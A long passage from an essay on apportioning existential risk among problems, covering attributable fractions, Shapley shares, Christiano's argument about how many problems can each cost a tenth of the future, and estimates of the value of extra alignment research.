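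Some shares add up to the wrong total because they are calculated with the wrong denominator. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example where a fifth of the population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, three tenths have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The usual formula gives fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 percent, which add up to 54.2 percent, although the exposures together account for only about 44 percent of cases. The fractions are too high because applying the formula to one exposure at a time in effect assumes that everyone else has a normal risk. Dividing the extra cases from each exposure by the actual number of cases gives 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to the correct total.

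Other methods prevent the fractions from adding up to more than the whole. *The fraction of cancer attributable to modifiable risk factors*, a study of the United Kingdom in 2015, puts the risk factors in order and applies each fraction only to the cases that earlier factors have not explained. The same arithmetic assigned 20 futures to the pandemic and then half of the remaining 80 to AI. The total can't exceed 100 percent and is the same in any order, but each factor's share depends on the order. The study acknowledges that this method does not account for cases caused by factors acting together, such as tobacco and alcohol in oesophageal cancer.

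In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed a way to remove the dependence on order. They imagined eliminating the exposures from the population one after another, then averaged the resulting reductions in disease over every possible order. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell describe each of these reductions as the further reduction in disease from removing one risk factor when others are already gone.

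Order can matter a lot in real data. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (2009), Ruckinger, von Kries and Toschke tried the method on 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over. Smoking accounted for 3.9 percent of cardiovascular disease in one order and 20.8 percent in another, and averaged 11.4 percent over all orders. Being 60 or older accounted for 54.0 or 13.3 percent, depending on the order, and averaged 30.9 percent. When they left out high blood pressure, the average for age rose to 37.4 percent. They found the averages more plausible than the alternatives, but Columbia Public Health notes that no statistical test can show which method is right.

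### Shapley shares

Eide and Gefeller's average applies the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. For existential risk, a problem's Shapley share is how far total risk falls when that problem is solved, averaged over all the orders in which the problems on a list could be solved one at a time.

For the pandemic and AI there are two orders:

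- If people solve pandemics first, total risk falls from 60 to 50 percent, a contribution of 10. Solving alignment then lowers it from 50 to 0, a contribution of 50.
- If people solve alignment first, total risk falls from 60 to 20 percent, a contribution of 40. Solving pandemics then lowers it from 20 to 0, a contribution of 20.

The pandemic's share is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 percentage points, and AI's is (50 + 40)/2 = 45. The shares add up to 60 because the steps in each order reduce the risk from 60 percent to zero.

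| Way of counting | Pandemic | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone probability | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Point gain from solving this problem alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First cause, if the pandemic comes first | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| First cause, if AI comes first | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Shapley share | 15 | 45 | 60 |

People who agree about the dangers themselves can still report that AI accounts for 67, 75 or 83 percent of existential risk, depending on which number for AI they divide by the total risk of 60.

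Shapley shares have a strong mathematical justification because only they have all four properties that Sempere wants from any division of credit. The shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors receive equal shares, a contributor who never makes a difference receives nothing, and the shares in two separate undertakings add up to the shares in both taken together. The Shapley value also gives sensible answers where simple counterfactuals do not. For example, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference by the simple test, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

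His main argument is that maximizing counterfactual value can lead to worse decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two small projects cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project needed both donations. If they fund the small projects, each can claim only 10. Donors who try to maximize the good they can claim will therefore choose the large project, and the world will get 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so donors who maximize Shapley value will choose the better outcome.

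*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends counterfactual reasoning against arguments of this kind. A careful donor considers how the other will respond. If Bob would switch to a small project whenever Alice did, she would add 5 units by switching. If he would fund the large project in any case, she should join him, because that would add 15 units rather than 10. Ord had made a similar point in reply to Sempere. If Bob has already paid for the large project and Alice chooses by simply comparing Shapley values, she will fund a small project, which predictably makes the world worse.

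Sempere took up this objection in a more cautious sequel, *Shapley Values II* (2020). He suggested that people who consider only what they can still affect should leave anyone whose decision is already fixed out of the calculation. Alice would then be the only player, and her Shapley value would equal her counterfactual impact. But he warned that this approach lets people manipulate each other. If Bob knows that Alice will adapt to whatever he has done, he can commit his money to his favourite charity first and so get her to give to it too.

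The 2026 article mostly criticizes the cruder rule of dividing credit equally. It uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which four people are all needed to save a hundred lives, but one of them could instead save fifty alone elsewhere. His equal share of the hundred would be 25, so he would leave, and fifty fewer people would be saved. Sempere shows that the Shapley value avoids this mistake because it takes the man's alternative into account. It credits him with 62.5 lives if he joins the group, which is more than the fifty he could save alone.

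Most of this dispute matters little for dividing existential risk among problems. The right credit might help Alice and Bob cooperate, but pandemics and misalignment don't respond to incentives. Shapley shares are attractive for problems mainly because they add up to the whole. A commenter on the 2026 article pointed out that dividing a fixed amount of credit is a different task from deciding what to do. Solving pandemics now would gain 10 points, and solving them after alignment would gain 20. The Shapley share of 15 is the expected gain only for someone who thinks alignment is as likely as not to be solved by the time pandemics are solved.

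Because a Shapley share is an average, two problems can have the same share even when solving one would remove far more risk than solving the other, as the two extreme cases show. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and requires both a war and a virus. Each receives a Shapley share of 5 points, and preventing the war would remove the entire risk. If instead either of two laboratories would cause the catastrophe, each laboratory also receives 5 points, but correcting only one would remove none of the risk. Anyone choosing where to work needs to know which situation they are in, and can't tell from the Shapley shares alone.

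Shapley shares also depend on how people divide the risk into problems. Sempere acknowledged in his sequel that credit changes when agents merge or split up, and the same is true of problems. Suppose that the AI catastrophe in the example requires both a faulty training method and a developer reckless enough to use it. If these are listed as two problems, each receives 21.7 points. AI's combined share falls from 45 to 43.3 and the pandemic's rises from 15 to 16.7, although the total risk is unchanged. If either fault were enough and the two always occurred together, splitting AI into two problems would raise its combined share to 46.7. The pandemic's point gain is 10 in all three cases.

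The shares are also hard to estimate. Each combination of solved and unsolved problems needs its own estimate, so two problems require four estimates and eight require 256. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older piece he published in 2026, Sempere calls randomized trials of efforts to reduce existential risk impossible and Shapley values "even more impossible", since nobody can create all the alternative worlds. He still regards both as ideals to approximate. One crude approximation is to reduce an estimate of someone's impact in proportion to the number of people whose help was necessary.

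Levine makes a deeper criticism, citing the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causation into percentages is meaningless when several factors jointly determine an outcome. This is too harsh if it means that a Shapley share has no definite meaning, since it is a precisely defined average. But Kempthorne was right that such a percentage does not describe how the causes work, because the war and the virus do not each bring about half of the catastrophe.

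### What a list leaves out

All these methods divide only the risk that the listed problems create. Suppose a third danger, which nobody has thought of, has an independent 10 percent chance of destroying everything. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36 percent, and total risk is 64 percent. Solving both listed problems would lower the risk by 54 points, to 10 percent. The Shapley shares of the pandemic and AI are now 13.5 and 40.5 points, which add up to 54 of the 64 points of total risk.

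Checking the sums would not reveal the missing danger, because the stand-alone probabilities of the two listed risks still add up to 70 percent, more than the true total of 64 percent. Similarly, the five fractions for cancer of the oesophagus add up to more than 100 percent, though other causes may account for a quarter of the deaths. The loss shares of the pandemic and AI remain 20 and 50 percent, because an independent danger reduces the value of the present world and the solved world by the same factor. People can therefore estimate a loss share without a complete list, provided that the missing dangers are independent.

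If researchers later identified the third danger and added it to the list, its Shapley share would be 6.8 points. The pandemic's share would rise to 14.3 points and AI's to 42.8, because both would now receive some credit for futures that the new danger also threatens. Adding a cause can also lower the other shares. In the study of cardiovascular disease, the average share for age was 37.4 percent without high blood pressure on the list and 30.9 percent with it.

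Broader headings can make a list look complete without adding any knowledge. Levine observes that the main risk factors for breast cancer have a combined fraction of about 25 percent, which people have used to suggest that the other 75 percent is unexplained. But counting being over 15 as a risk factor would bring the figure to 100 percent. Similarly, a list of existential risks could cover nearly everything under "human technology", but nobody would learn from it what to fix.

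Ord's table includes a row for unforeseen risks of human origin, which he rates as high as engineered pandemics. Sempere also says he is more worried about unknown dangers than funders who concentrate on technical AI research are. The row is a sensible admission of ignorance, but unlike the other rows, it can't be given a loss share. That would require describing a world in which the problem has been solved, which nobody can do for a problem no one has identified. People can still take general precautions, such as building institutions that detect new dangers early, and estimate how much these would reduce total risk.

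Experience eventually reveals most hazards that a list of risks has left out. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends that regulators revise their policies as they learn from accidents and near misses, but makes an exception for existential risks because they are too rare to learn from and too destructive to wait for. An omission from a list of existential risks may never be corrected, because the omitted catastrophe could leave no survivors.

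Even a complete list of catastrophes would leave out the value lost in futures where humanity survives but does not flourish. If surviving futures in the original example achieved only 60 percent of the best feasible value, solving both problems would raise the expected value from 24 to 60, and the remaining 40 points of lost value could not be attributed to any catastrophe.

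## How many problems can each cost a tenth of the future?

If problems are independent, the shares of the future's value that remain after each one multiply. A few problems that each destroy a tenth of that value would therefore leave much of it, but many would leave almost nothing. Christiano used this argument to explain to AI Impacts why he was less pessimistic than most people who worry about AI. He said most things can't destroy a tenth of the future's expected value, because then no value would remain. He guessed that a hundred such problems would leave far less than a thousandth of it, and the calculated figure is about 1 part in 38,000.

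He argued that, before anyone examines the detailed arguments about AI, the probability that the alignment problem makes the future so much worse should be low, especially as the people who build AI will presumably try to make it do what they want. The arguments for danger then have to be strong enough to overcome that low starting probability. In 2021 he repeated the arithmetic to Filan for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that a problem that makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse is among the worst there are, because the future can't take "that many 20% hits".

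### From the arithmetic to a low prior

Spelled out, the argument of 2019 has four steps:

1. If n separate problems each have a loss share of 10 percent, the future is worth only 0.9ⁿ of what it would be worth if people solved them all.
2. The future as things stand is worth a substantial fraction of that amount.
3. Therefore n is small.
4. A great many things might go wrong, so any given one is unlikely to be among the few that cost a tenth.

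Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the interview in *Alignment Newsletter #80*, similarly argued that if too many things did this much damage, "there would be no expected value left".

The upper limit on n depends on how much value remains. The table gives the largest number of separate, equally harmful problems that would leave at least a half, a tenth or a hundredth of the value.

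| Loss share of each problem | At least half remains | At least a tenth remains | At least a hundredth remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| 10% | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A 22nd problem with a loss share of 10 percent would bring the remaining value just below a tenth. If existential catastrophes were the only losses and Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 were right, 83 percent of the future's value would remain, so only one problem could have a loss share that large. In Ord's table that problem is AI, the only source of risk he rates as high as 1 in 10.

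The last step also requires a long list of candidates. Ord names eleven sources of risk, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions. If each of them reduced the value of the future by a tenth, 31 percent would still remain, so someone who starts with a short list of serious dangers learns little from the limit. If at least a tenth of the value is to remain, at most 21 problems can each cause a reduction that large, so with a thousand candidates the prior for each is at most 2.1 percent.

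But researchers singled out alignment because of particular arguments, not at random from a thousand things that might go wrong, and good arguments can outweigh a low prior. If evidence is 50 times as likely to turn up for a serious problem as for a harmless one, it raises a probability of 2.1 percent to 52 percent. Christiano accepts this, since he ended up at 10 percent doominess. He disagrees with more pessimistic researchers mostly about how strong the evidence is.

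### Problems that share a catastrophe

Multiplying loss shares assumes that the problems are independent. Suppose the only danger is a catastrophe that has a 10 percent probability and requires a hundred causes together, as Harth's catastrophe required both the war and the virus. Each cause then has a loss share of 10 percent, yet the expected value of the future is still 90 percent of what it would be without the catastrophe. In a case like this, any number of problems can each have a loss share of 10 percent.

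Mutually exclusive catastrophes also leave more value than independent ones with the same loss shares. If there are a hundred of them, each with a probability of 1/109, humanity survives with a probability of 9/109, or about 8 percent. Solving any one of them would raise this to 10/109, so each has a loss share of exactly 10 percent. About 3,000 times as much value remains as with a hundred independent problems that each have a loss share of 10 percent.

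The problems on real lists overlap a good deal. Hostility between governments, reckless competition to build AI, and misaligned AI might each reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth, largely through the same disasters. If so, they count as one problem toward the limit rather than three. The limit therefore applies more to clusters of related problems than to the separate problems people list.

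### Why assume that the future is not bleak?

Readers' objections under Shah's newsletter mostly concern the second step. One reader on the forum LessWrong checked the transcript and still could not see why the argument should persuade anyone. It seemed to start from an agreement that the future has considerable expected value and conclude that large losses are unlikely, with no reason given for the agreement. The reader thought there were good general reasons to expect the future not to be so bleak, but noted that Christiano had not used them.

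Shah also posted the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter imagined ten "death stars" in space, each very likely to destroy the Earth. The first reduces the Earth's expected value from 100 to 10, the second from 10 to 1, the third from 1 to 0.1, and so on. Each has a loss share of 90 percent, yet after all ten the expected value is still above zero, at a ten-billionth of the original.

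The arithmetic alone can't rule out such a situation. It shows only that anyone who believes in ten death stars must also believe that the future is worth almost nothing, which a consistent pessimist will accept. Replying that the future must be worth a lot assumes what is in dispute.

For the argument to work, the future has to keep a substantial fraction of what it could have been worth, not just be worth a lot in absolute terms. A future that lost a tenth of its remaining value a hundred times would keep about one part in 38,000. If the best future would contain 10³⁰ happy lives, that is still more than 10²⁵, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

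Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be, then moved closer to 10 percent, and after further analysis settled on 5 to 10 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance of survival that he uses elsewhere gives an expected value of 4 to 8 percent of the best feasible future. On these estimates, 23 to 30 separate problems could each cost a tenth of the future. On his earlier estimate, at least 45 could.

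Candidates are easy to find. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a future in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and abundance, then lists ways it might still fall far short. Its inhabitants might create far fewer people than would be ideal, treat digital minds as property, design new kinds of beings around a mistaken theory of wellbeing, or let whoever arrives first claim the resources of space. They might also tolerate too much suffering, ban the most valuable experiences, or fill the universe with identical lives. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* adds that for most such choices, no option would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

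Suppose there are nine independent mistakes of this kind, and each has a 25 percent chance of destroying 80 percent of the value. Each has a loss share of 20 percent, and all nine together leave 13 percent of the value. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly bleak estimate doesn't require extreme assumptions.

*No Easy Eutopia* models the value of the future as a product of many factors, so ten factors at 90 percent of their best level give only 35 percent of the best value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. About 440 factors at 90 percent would give a fraction that small. The same critique also objects that a product of positive factors cannot be negative, although some futures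 would be worse than nothing.

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that a narrow target does not imply an expected value near zero. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, but aircraft are everywhere because engineers aim at flight. People who wanted to do what is best might likewise find and correct many moral mistakes together. Suppose the future's value is the product of a hundred factors, and there is a 10 percent chance that people get them all exactly right. Otherwise, every factor ends up at 90 percent. The expected value is then slightly above 10 percent of the best possible, even though nine futures out of ten are worth only about 1/38,000 of it.

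### Fragile and robust worlds

A commenter on LessWrong defended Christiano's argument without assuming a good future. We might live in a fragile world, where a hundred things each cut its value by 10 percent, or a robust one, where nothing does. If the two would otherwise be equally valuable, the robust world is worth about 38,000 times as much (the commenter said 10,000). Robust worlds therefore hold nearly all the expected value, unless we are almost certain to be in a fragile one.

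The value-weighted probability of a hypothesis expresses this precisely. It is the share of total expected value that comes from the worlds in which the hypothesis is true. Let p be the ordinary probability that our world is fragile, v_f the value of a fragile world and v_r the value of a robust one. The value-weighted probability of fragility is

p × v_f / (p × v_f + (1 − p) × v_r).

If the value of a robust world, v_r, is 1, then the value of a fragile world, v_f, is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266. When the two kinds of world are equally likely, fragile worlds account for about 0.003 percent of the expected value. At a 99.99 percent probability of a fragile world, fragile worlds contribute 0.0000266 to the expected value and robust worlds contribute 0.0001, so fragile worlds account for about 21 percent. They would account for half only at a probability of about 99.997 percent.

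The effect is much weaker for worlds with fewer problems. The table compares robust worlds with worlds that contain different numbers of separate problems, each of which takes away a tenth of the future's expected value.

| Number of problems in a fragile world | Value that remains | Weight if its probability is 50% | Weight if its probability is 90% | Weight if its probability is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
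| 5 | 59% | 37% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 22 | 9.8% | 9% | 47% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 21% |

Someone who is 90 percent sure that the world has 22 such problems should still give the 22-problem case almost half the weight. So the defence works well against a hundred large problems but poorly against twenty.

Weighting by value yields a low prior without any assumption about how good the future is, provided the list of candidate problems is long. Suppose someone has a hundred candidates and considers every number of costly problems from 0 to 100 equally likely. They expect 50 costly problems on average, so the ordinary prior for each candidate is 50 percent. Weighting by value lowers the average to 9 and the prior to 9 percent. With only 20 candidates, the same calculation lowers the prior from 50 to 32 percent.

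The commenter thought similar reasoning applied within a single world. If there are several ways for things to go well, almost all the expected value comes from those that need the least luck. The reasoning might also apply to moral uncertainty, because if our world is a lost cause according to one moral view, then by that view's standards its influence is better used on decisions in other worlds. The commenter concluded that in all these cases, a plan shouldn't depend mainly on a very large number of things all going right.

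Another participant objected that the worlds may not be a random mixture. Perhaps 99.99 percent of them are robust or 99.99 percent are fragile, and in the second case ours is probably fragile. But if the two hypotheses are equally likely, more than 99.9 percent of the expected value still comes from the one where most worlds are robust, and the objector withdrew the point. Someone else suspected that the difference still mattered. It could matter to someone risk-averse, because one unknown fact would settle the fate of nearly every world at once, but it doesn't change the expected value.

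### What will probably happen

Value-weighting gives little comfort. A commenter compared our situation with that of someone falling from a 90-story building. Most of this person's expected utility lies in worlds where a net catches them or beings simulating the world intervene, although they die in nearly all worlds. Suppose the chance of a net is one in a million and death is otherwise certain. The value-weighted probability of the net is then 100 percent, so the person should do whatever would help if there were a net, even though they will almost certainly die.

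The same commenter noted that humanity's survival so far doesn't show that our world is robust. If fragile worlds mostly perish through technologies that nobody has invented yet, they are just as likely as robust worlds to have survived to the present. So if we initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that our world is fragile, our survival doesn't change that probability.

Readers also argued about the terminology. One asked that summaries of Christiano's interviews make clear that he was discussing "value-conditioned probabilities", because the original claim was misleading without this. Another objected to calling them probabilities at all. Value-weighted probabilities add up to one, as probabilities do, but they don't measure how likely anything is. They can also be negative or exceed one if some futures have negative value, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities of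 any kind.

However, Christiano's 10 percent was an expected loss, which already includes this weighting because the most valuable worlds influence the averages most. Suppose a robust world and a fragile world with a hundred problems are equally likely. Each problem has a loss share of 10 percent in the fragile world and zero in the robust world, so a simple average gives 5 percent. But if the robust world is worth 1, solving one problem raises the fragile world's value only from 0.0000266 to 0.0000295. The correct loss share, calculated from the average value of the two worlds with and without the problem, is 0.0003 percent.

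A person could therefore consistently believe that there is a 50 percent chance of losing nearly everything and that no single problem makes the future even a thousandth of a percent worse in expectation. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect few separate problems to have large loss shares, but it doesn't show that humanity is likely to be fine.

### Where effort makes a difference

Weighting worlds by their value can also mislead people about what to do. One commenter observed that if robust worlds are certain to turn out well whatever their inhabitants do, then worrying about them is pointless and we should act as if we are in a fragile world. For decisions, the right weight for a world is its probability multiplied by the difference that effort makes there.

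Suppose a world is equally likely to have zero, one or a hundred serious problems. It would be worth 100 if people solved them all, and each unsolved problem reduces its value by a tenth. The table compares each kind of world's share of the expected value with its share of the expected gain from solving one problem.

| Number of costly problems | Value of the world | Share of expected value | Gain from solving one problem | Share of expected gain |
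|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52.6% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 90 | 47.4% | 10 | 99.997% |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.003% |

Worlds where no problem would reduce the future's value by a tenth account for more than half of the expected value, but none of the expected gain from solving such a problem. Worlds with a hundred such problems add little to either total, because solving one leaves 99 others. Someone deciding how to work on alignment should therefore assume that it is a serious problem and that few others are as bad.

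The gain can be much larger than 10 points if a civilization's response matters more. The same commenter described worlds where one very risky thing reduces the value of the future by 10 percent if people take it seriously and by 90 percent if they don't. The difference is 80 points, so these worlds count eight times as much as equally likely worlds where effort gains 10 points. If they are probable enough, they should dominate our decisions.

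If MacAskill's estimates are right, the argument still shows that at most about 30 separate problems can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, and that planners can ignore the possibility of a hundred such problems unless it is nearly certain. It does not justify planning for a world in which alignment is solved without deliberate effort. Such a safe world may be likely, and its probability still matters when choosing between alignment and projects that would also do good in safe worlds. For example, a safe world might have a probability of 90 percent, and a world where alignment is the only problem that reduces the future's value might have a probability of 10 percent. Solving alignment would then gain 1 point in expectation instead of 10, so a project that would add 2 points in either world would be better.

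## From a share of risk to the value of research

How much good one more researcher would do by working on a problem depends on the problem's loss share, how far research can reduce that loss, and how many people are already working on it. In 2019, Christiano also gave rough figures for the last two, which turned his doominess figure of 10 percent into an estimate of the value of one person's work.

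### One part in 20,000

AI Impacts had asked him whether work on reducing the risk from AI was valuable. His calculation went as follows:

1. Failure to align AI makes the future 10 percent worse in expectation.
2. If enough people understood the problem well in advance, they might cut the loss to 5 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points.
3. One more person could contribute a thousandth of that gain.
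4. The result is 5% × 1/1,000 = 0.005%, or 1 part in 20,000 of the future's expected value.

Christiano called this "a good deal". If the loss consisted entirely of a chance that everyone now alive dies, one person's work would prevent about 400,000 deaths in expectation, not counting future generations.

Every input is a guess, and Christiano qualified the cut to 5 percent with a "maybe". Later in the interview, he said that a thousand full-time people might halve the risk in 20 years. If the thousandth comes from that estimate, 1 in 20,000 is the value of a 20-year career, and a single year's work is worth 1 in 400,000. Both figures are averages over the thousand people, and the first few would probably achieve more than the last few.

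His general formula multiplied the fraction of the future lost by the "elasticity of that to effort" and divided the result by the amount of effort. Elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose 200 people work on alignment and 1 percent more effort would shrink the loss by 0.1 percent, an elasticity of 0.1. One more person adds 0.5 percent to the effort and so removes 0.05 percent of the loss. Since the loss is 10 percent of the future's value, that person saves 0.005 percent of that value, again 1 in 20,000.

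This is the same calculation as the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which charity evaluators and careers advisers use to compare problems:

value of one more person = importance × tractability × neglectedness.

The good done by one more person working on a problem equals the problem's importance times its tractability times its neglectedness. Importance is the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve by increasing effort by 1 percent, and neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to the effort. A loss share supplies only the importance. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the equation holds by definition, so it doesn't show how useful future work will be.

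The other inputs can change just as much. Christiano's 2026 estimate of a 15 percent risk of losing control of AI within three years suggests a larger loss than he assumed in 2019. But in three years, a thousand people can do only 3,000 person-years of work, compared with 20,000 in his original example. So alignment may have become more important while a new researcher's chance of making a difference has fallen.

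### Equal shares with unequal returns

A 10 percent loss share can result from different combinations of failure probability and damage. The table shows what a small improvement is worth in three such cases, as a percentage of the solved world's value.

| Chance that the problem stays unsolved | Value destroyed if it does | Loss share | Gain from a solution becoming 1 point likelier | Gain from failure destroying 1 point less |
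|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

A 10 percent chance of losing everything and the certain loss of a tenth have the same expected loss, but raising the chance of a solution by one percentage point is worth ten times as much in the first case. Research that makes failure less damaging is worth more in the second. A laboratory that knew only the loss share could not tell which kind of research to fund.

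Christiano avoids this difficulty by assuming that people can halve the loss, which gains 5 percent in every row. But halving it by finding a solution means raising the chance of success by 5 percentage points in the top row and by 50 in the bottom one. The 5-point increase is not necessarily easier to achieve, because if everyone else's efforts already succeed in nine futures out of ten, the problem may be exceptionally hard in the tenth, and an extra researcher may be able to do little there.

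### Work that others will do anyway

An estimate of risk can either include or leave out the effect of future work to reduce it. The best-known estimate that leaves some of that work out comes from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. A week before Christiano's interview, AI Impacts asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research". In the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (AI Impacts, 2019), he said 80 to 90 percent, worried that 90 was far too confident, and then said it still felt more like 90.

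His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways first and their developers would fix the causes. If AI instead went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more, though he trusted this number even less than the others.

Readers disagreed about what the 90 percent meant. In Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, it is the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. The interview summary defines it more narrowly, as the chance that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" even if longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future) do nothing more. In Rohin Shah's own newsletter, it is the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without more work by longtermists. One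 reader complained that these are different claims. For example, AI could lock in bad values without killing anyone. Shah replied that he had meant only conflicts between the goals of AI systems and those of humans, and that he preferred the summary's wording. He added that at another time of day he might have said 80 or 95 percent.

They also disagreed about what followed from it. One was puzzled that Shah seemed to be telling longtermists to care less about AI, since a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe sounded like a reason to spend much more on preventing it. Shah answered that he supported safety research and was arguing only that longtermists overestimated the risk. He thought the difference could matter because someone who accepted his figure might decide that biosecurity or global governance was more important.

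Both positions are reasonable, because the 10 percent is the estimated risk if longtermists do nothing more, and they will obviously do something. Shah guessed that their work might halve the risk to 1 in 20, or reduce it to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 if they made a surprisingly large effort. He stressed that these numbers were even more made up than the 10 percent.

By Shah's guesses, the work he already expected from longtermists lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and a much larger effort would lower it by only another 1 to 1.7. The smaller gain is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to join them. Christiano also spoke of going from 10 percent to 5, but his 10 percent was the loss he expected after everything people were likely to do, so additional work could still achieve his 5-point reduction. The same two numbers therefore imply a much higher value for a new researcher's work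 in Christiano's case than in Shah's.

Shah later became more worried about sudden jumps in AI's abilities. He raised his estimate of the risk without longtermists by about 5 points, to roughly 15 percent, and his estimate of the risk with them by about 4 points, to roughly 9 percent. The second figure, his overall estimate of the danger, nearly doubled from 5 percent, but the benefit of longtermists' work grew only from 5 to 6 points.

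By December 2025 he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he still saw no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment was the default outcome. He told 80,000 Hours that the arguments made it plausible, which was "sufficient to justify a significant amount of effort". Work on a risk can be worthwhile even if the risk is unlikely, provided the work can reduce it.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

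Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, even to within a factor of ten. To reason about such problems, the philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes that each takes a fixed amount of work to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. When we have no idea how large that amount is, he suggests treating every doubling of the total work as equally likely to bring success. Going from 100 to 200 person-years is then as likely to solve the problem as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

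Let z be the work people have done so far without success, y the greatest difficulty that seems plausible, and p the probability that y would be enough. The chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is

p / (z × ln(y/z)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying this by B, the benefit of a solution, gives the value of that unit. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, matches the terms to the familiar framework. B is the importance, 1/z the neglectedness, and p / ln(y/z) the tractability.

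Because of the logarithm, a problem's difficulty affects its tractability surprisingly little. If y is 100 times the work done so far, the logarithm is 4.6, and if y is 10,000 times as much, it is 9.2. A problem that might be a hundred times harder is only half as tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion from the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling their resources. That share is rarely close to 100 percent and, for solvable problems, rarely below 1 percent. Perpetual motion machines are an exception, because p is practically zero.

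When others are also working on a problem, extra research usually just makes the solution arrive sooner. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. An extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22. The formula here uses the annual budget instead of total past spending, because an extra dollar saves less time when the budget is larger.

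Unlike fusion, alignment has a deadline. Finding a solution a year sooner is worth a great deal if it then arrives just before dangerous AI does, and much less if it would have arrived in time anyway or still comes too late. The value of one more person's work therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of a solution by the deadline.

Suppose people have done 1,000 person-years of research and will do another 15,000 before the deadline. Suppose also that solving the problem takes between 1,000 and 1,024,000 person-years in total, and that each of the ten doublings in that range is equally likely to bring success. Each doubling then has a 10 percent chance, and going from 1,000 to 16,000 takes four doublings, so the chance of a solution in time is 40 percent. If failure destroys a sixth of the future's value on average, the loss share is 60% × 1/6 = 10%.

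If one more person works on the problem for 20 years, the chance of success rises by 20 / (16,000 × 6.93), or about 0.018 percentage points. Multiplying by a sixth gives 1 part in 33,000 of the future's value, close to Christiano's 1 in 20,000. If we left out the 15,000 person-years still to come, we would divide by 1,000 instead of 16,000 and get a result about sixteen times too high.

Halving the loss in this example would take three more doublings, or 112,000 extra person-years. That is more than five times what Christiano's thousand people would provide, so his guess assumes that progress on alignment is considerably easier than in this example.

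AI might do the extra work. Shah told Wiblin that systems that can speed up AI research in general should speed up alignment research about as much, if companies are willing to spend the computing power. If machines did the equivalent of 112,000 person-years of work before the deadline, the loss share in the example would fall to 5 percent, but the value of one more human career would fall to an eighth of what it was, about 1 in 270,000. Shah is less confident that AI will speed up governance, partly because people may not want to use it for that. Additional human effort may therefore be worth more in governance.

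The assumption about doublings fails if people know something about the structure of the problem. Cotton-Barratt mentions projects with a large, predictable component, which cannot succeed without a certain amount of work. For example, doubling the spending on a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing by itself, since even distributing one costs far more.

Christiano's own view of difficulty doesn't fit the assumption either. He told AI Impacts that many randomly chosen problems about algorithms are impossible, that most of the others take between one and a hundred years of effort, and that few are possible but enormously hard. If alignment follows this pattern, it is probably either fairly easy or impossible, and one more researcher would seldom decide the outcome. Shah disagreed in his newsletter that alignment is a clean algorithmic problem, because nobody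 has stated it precisely enough. He expects messier problems to take longer.

### Partial solutions, useless research and harm

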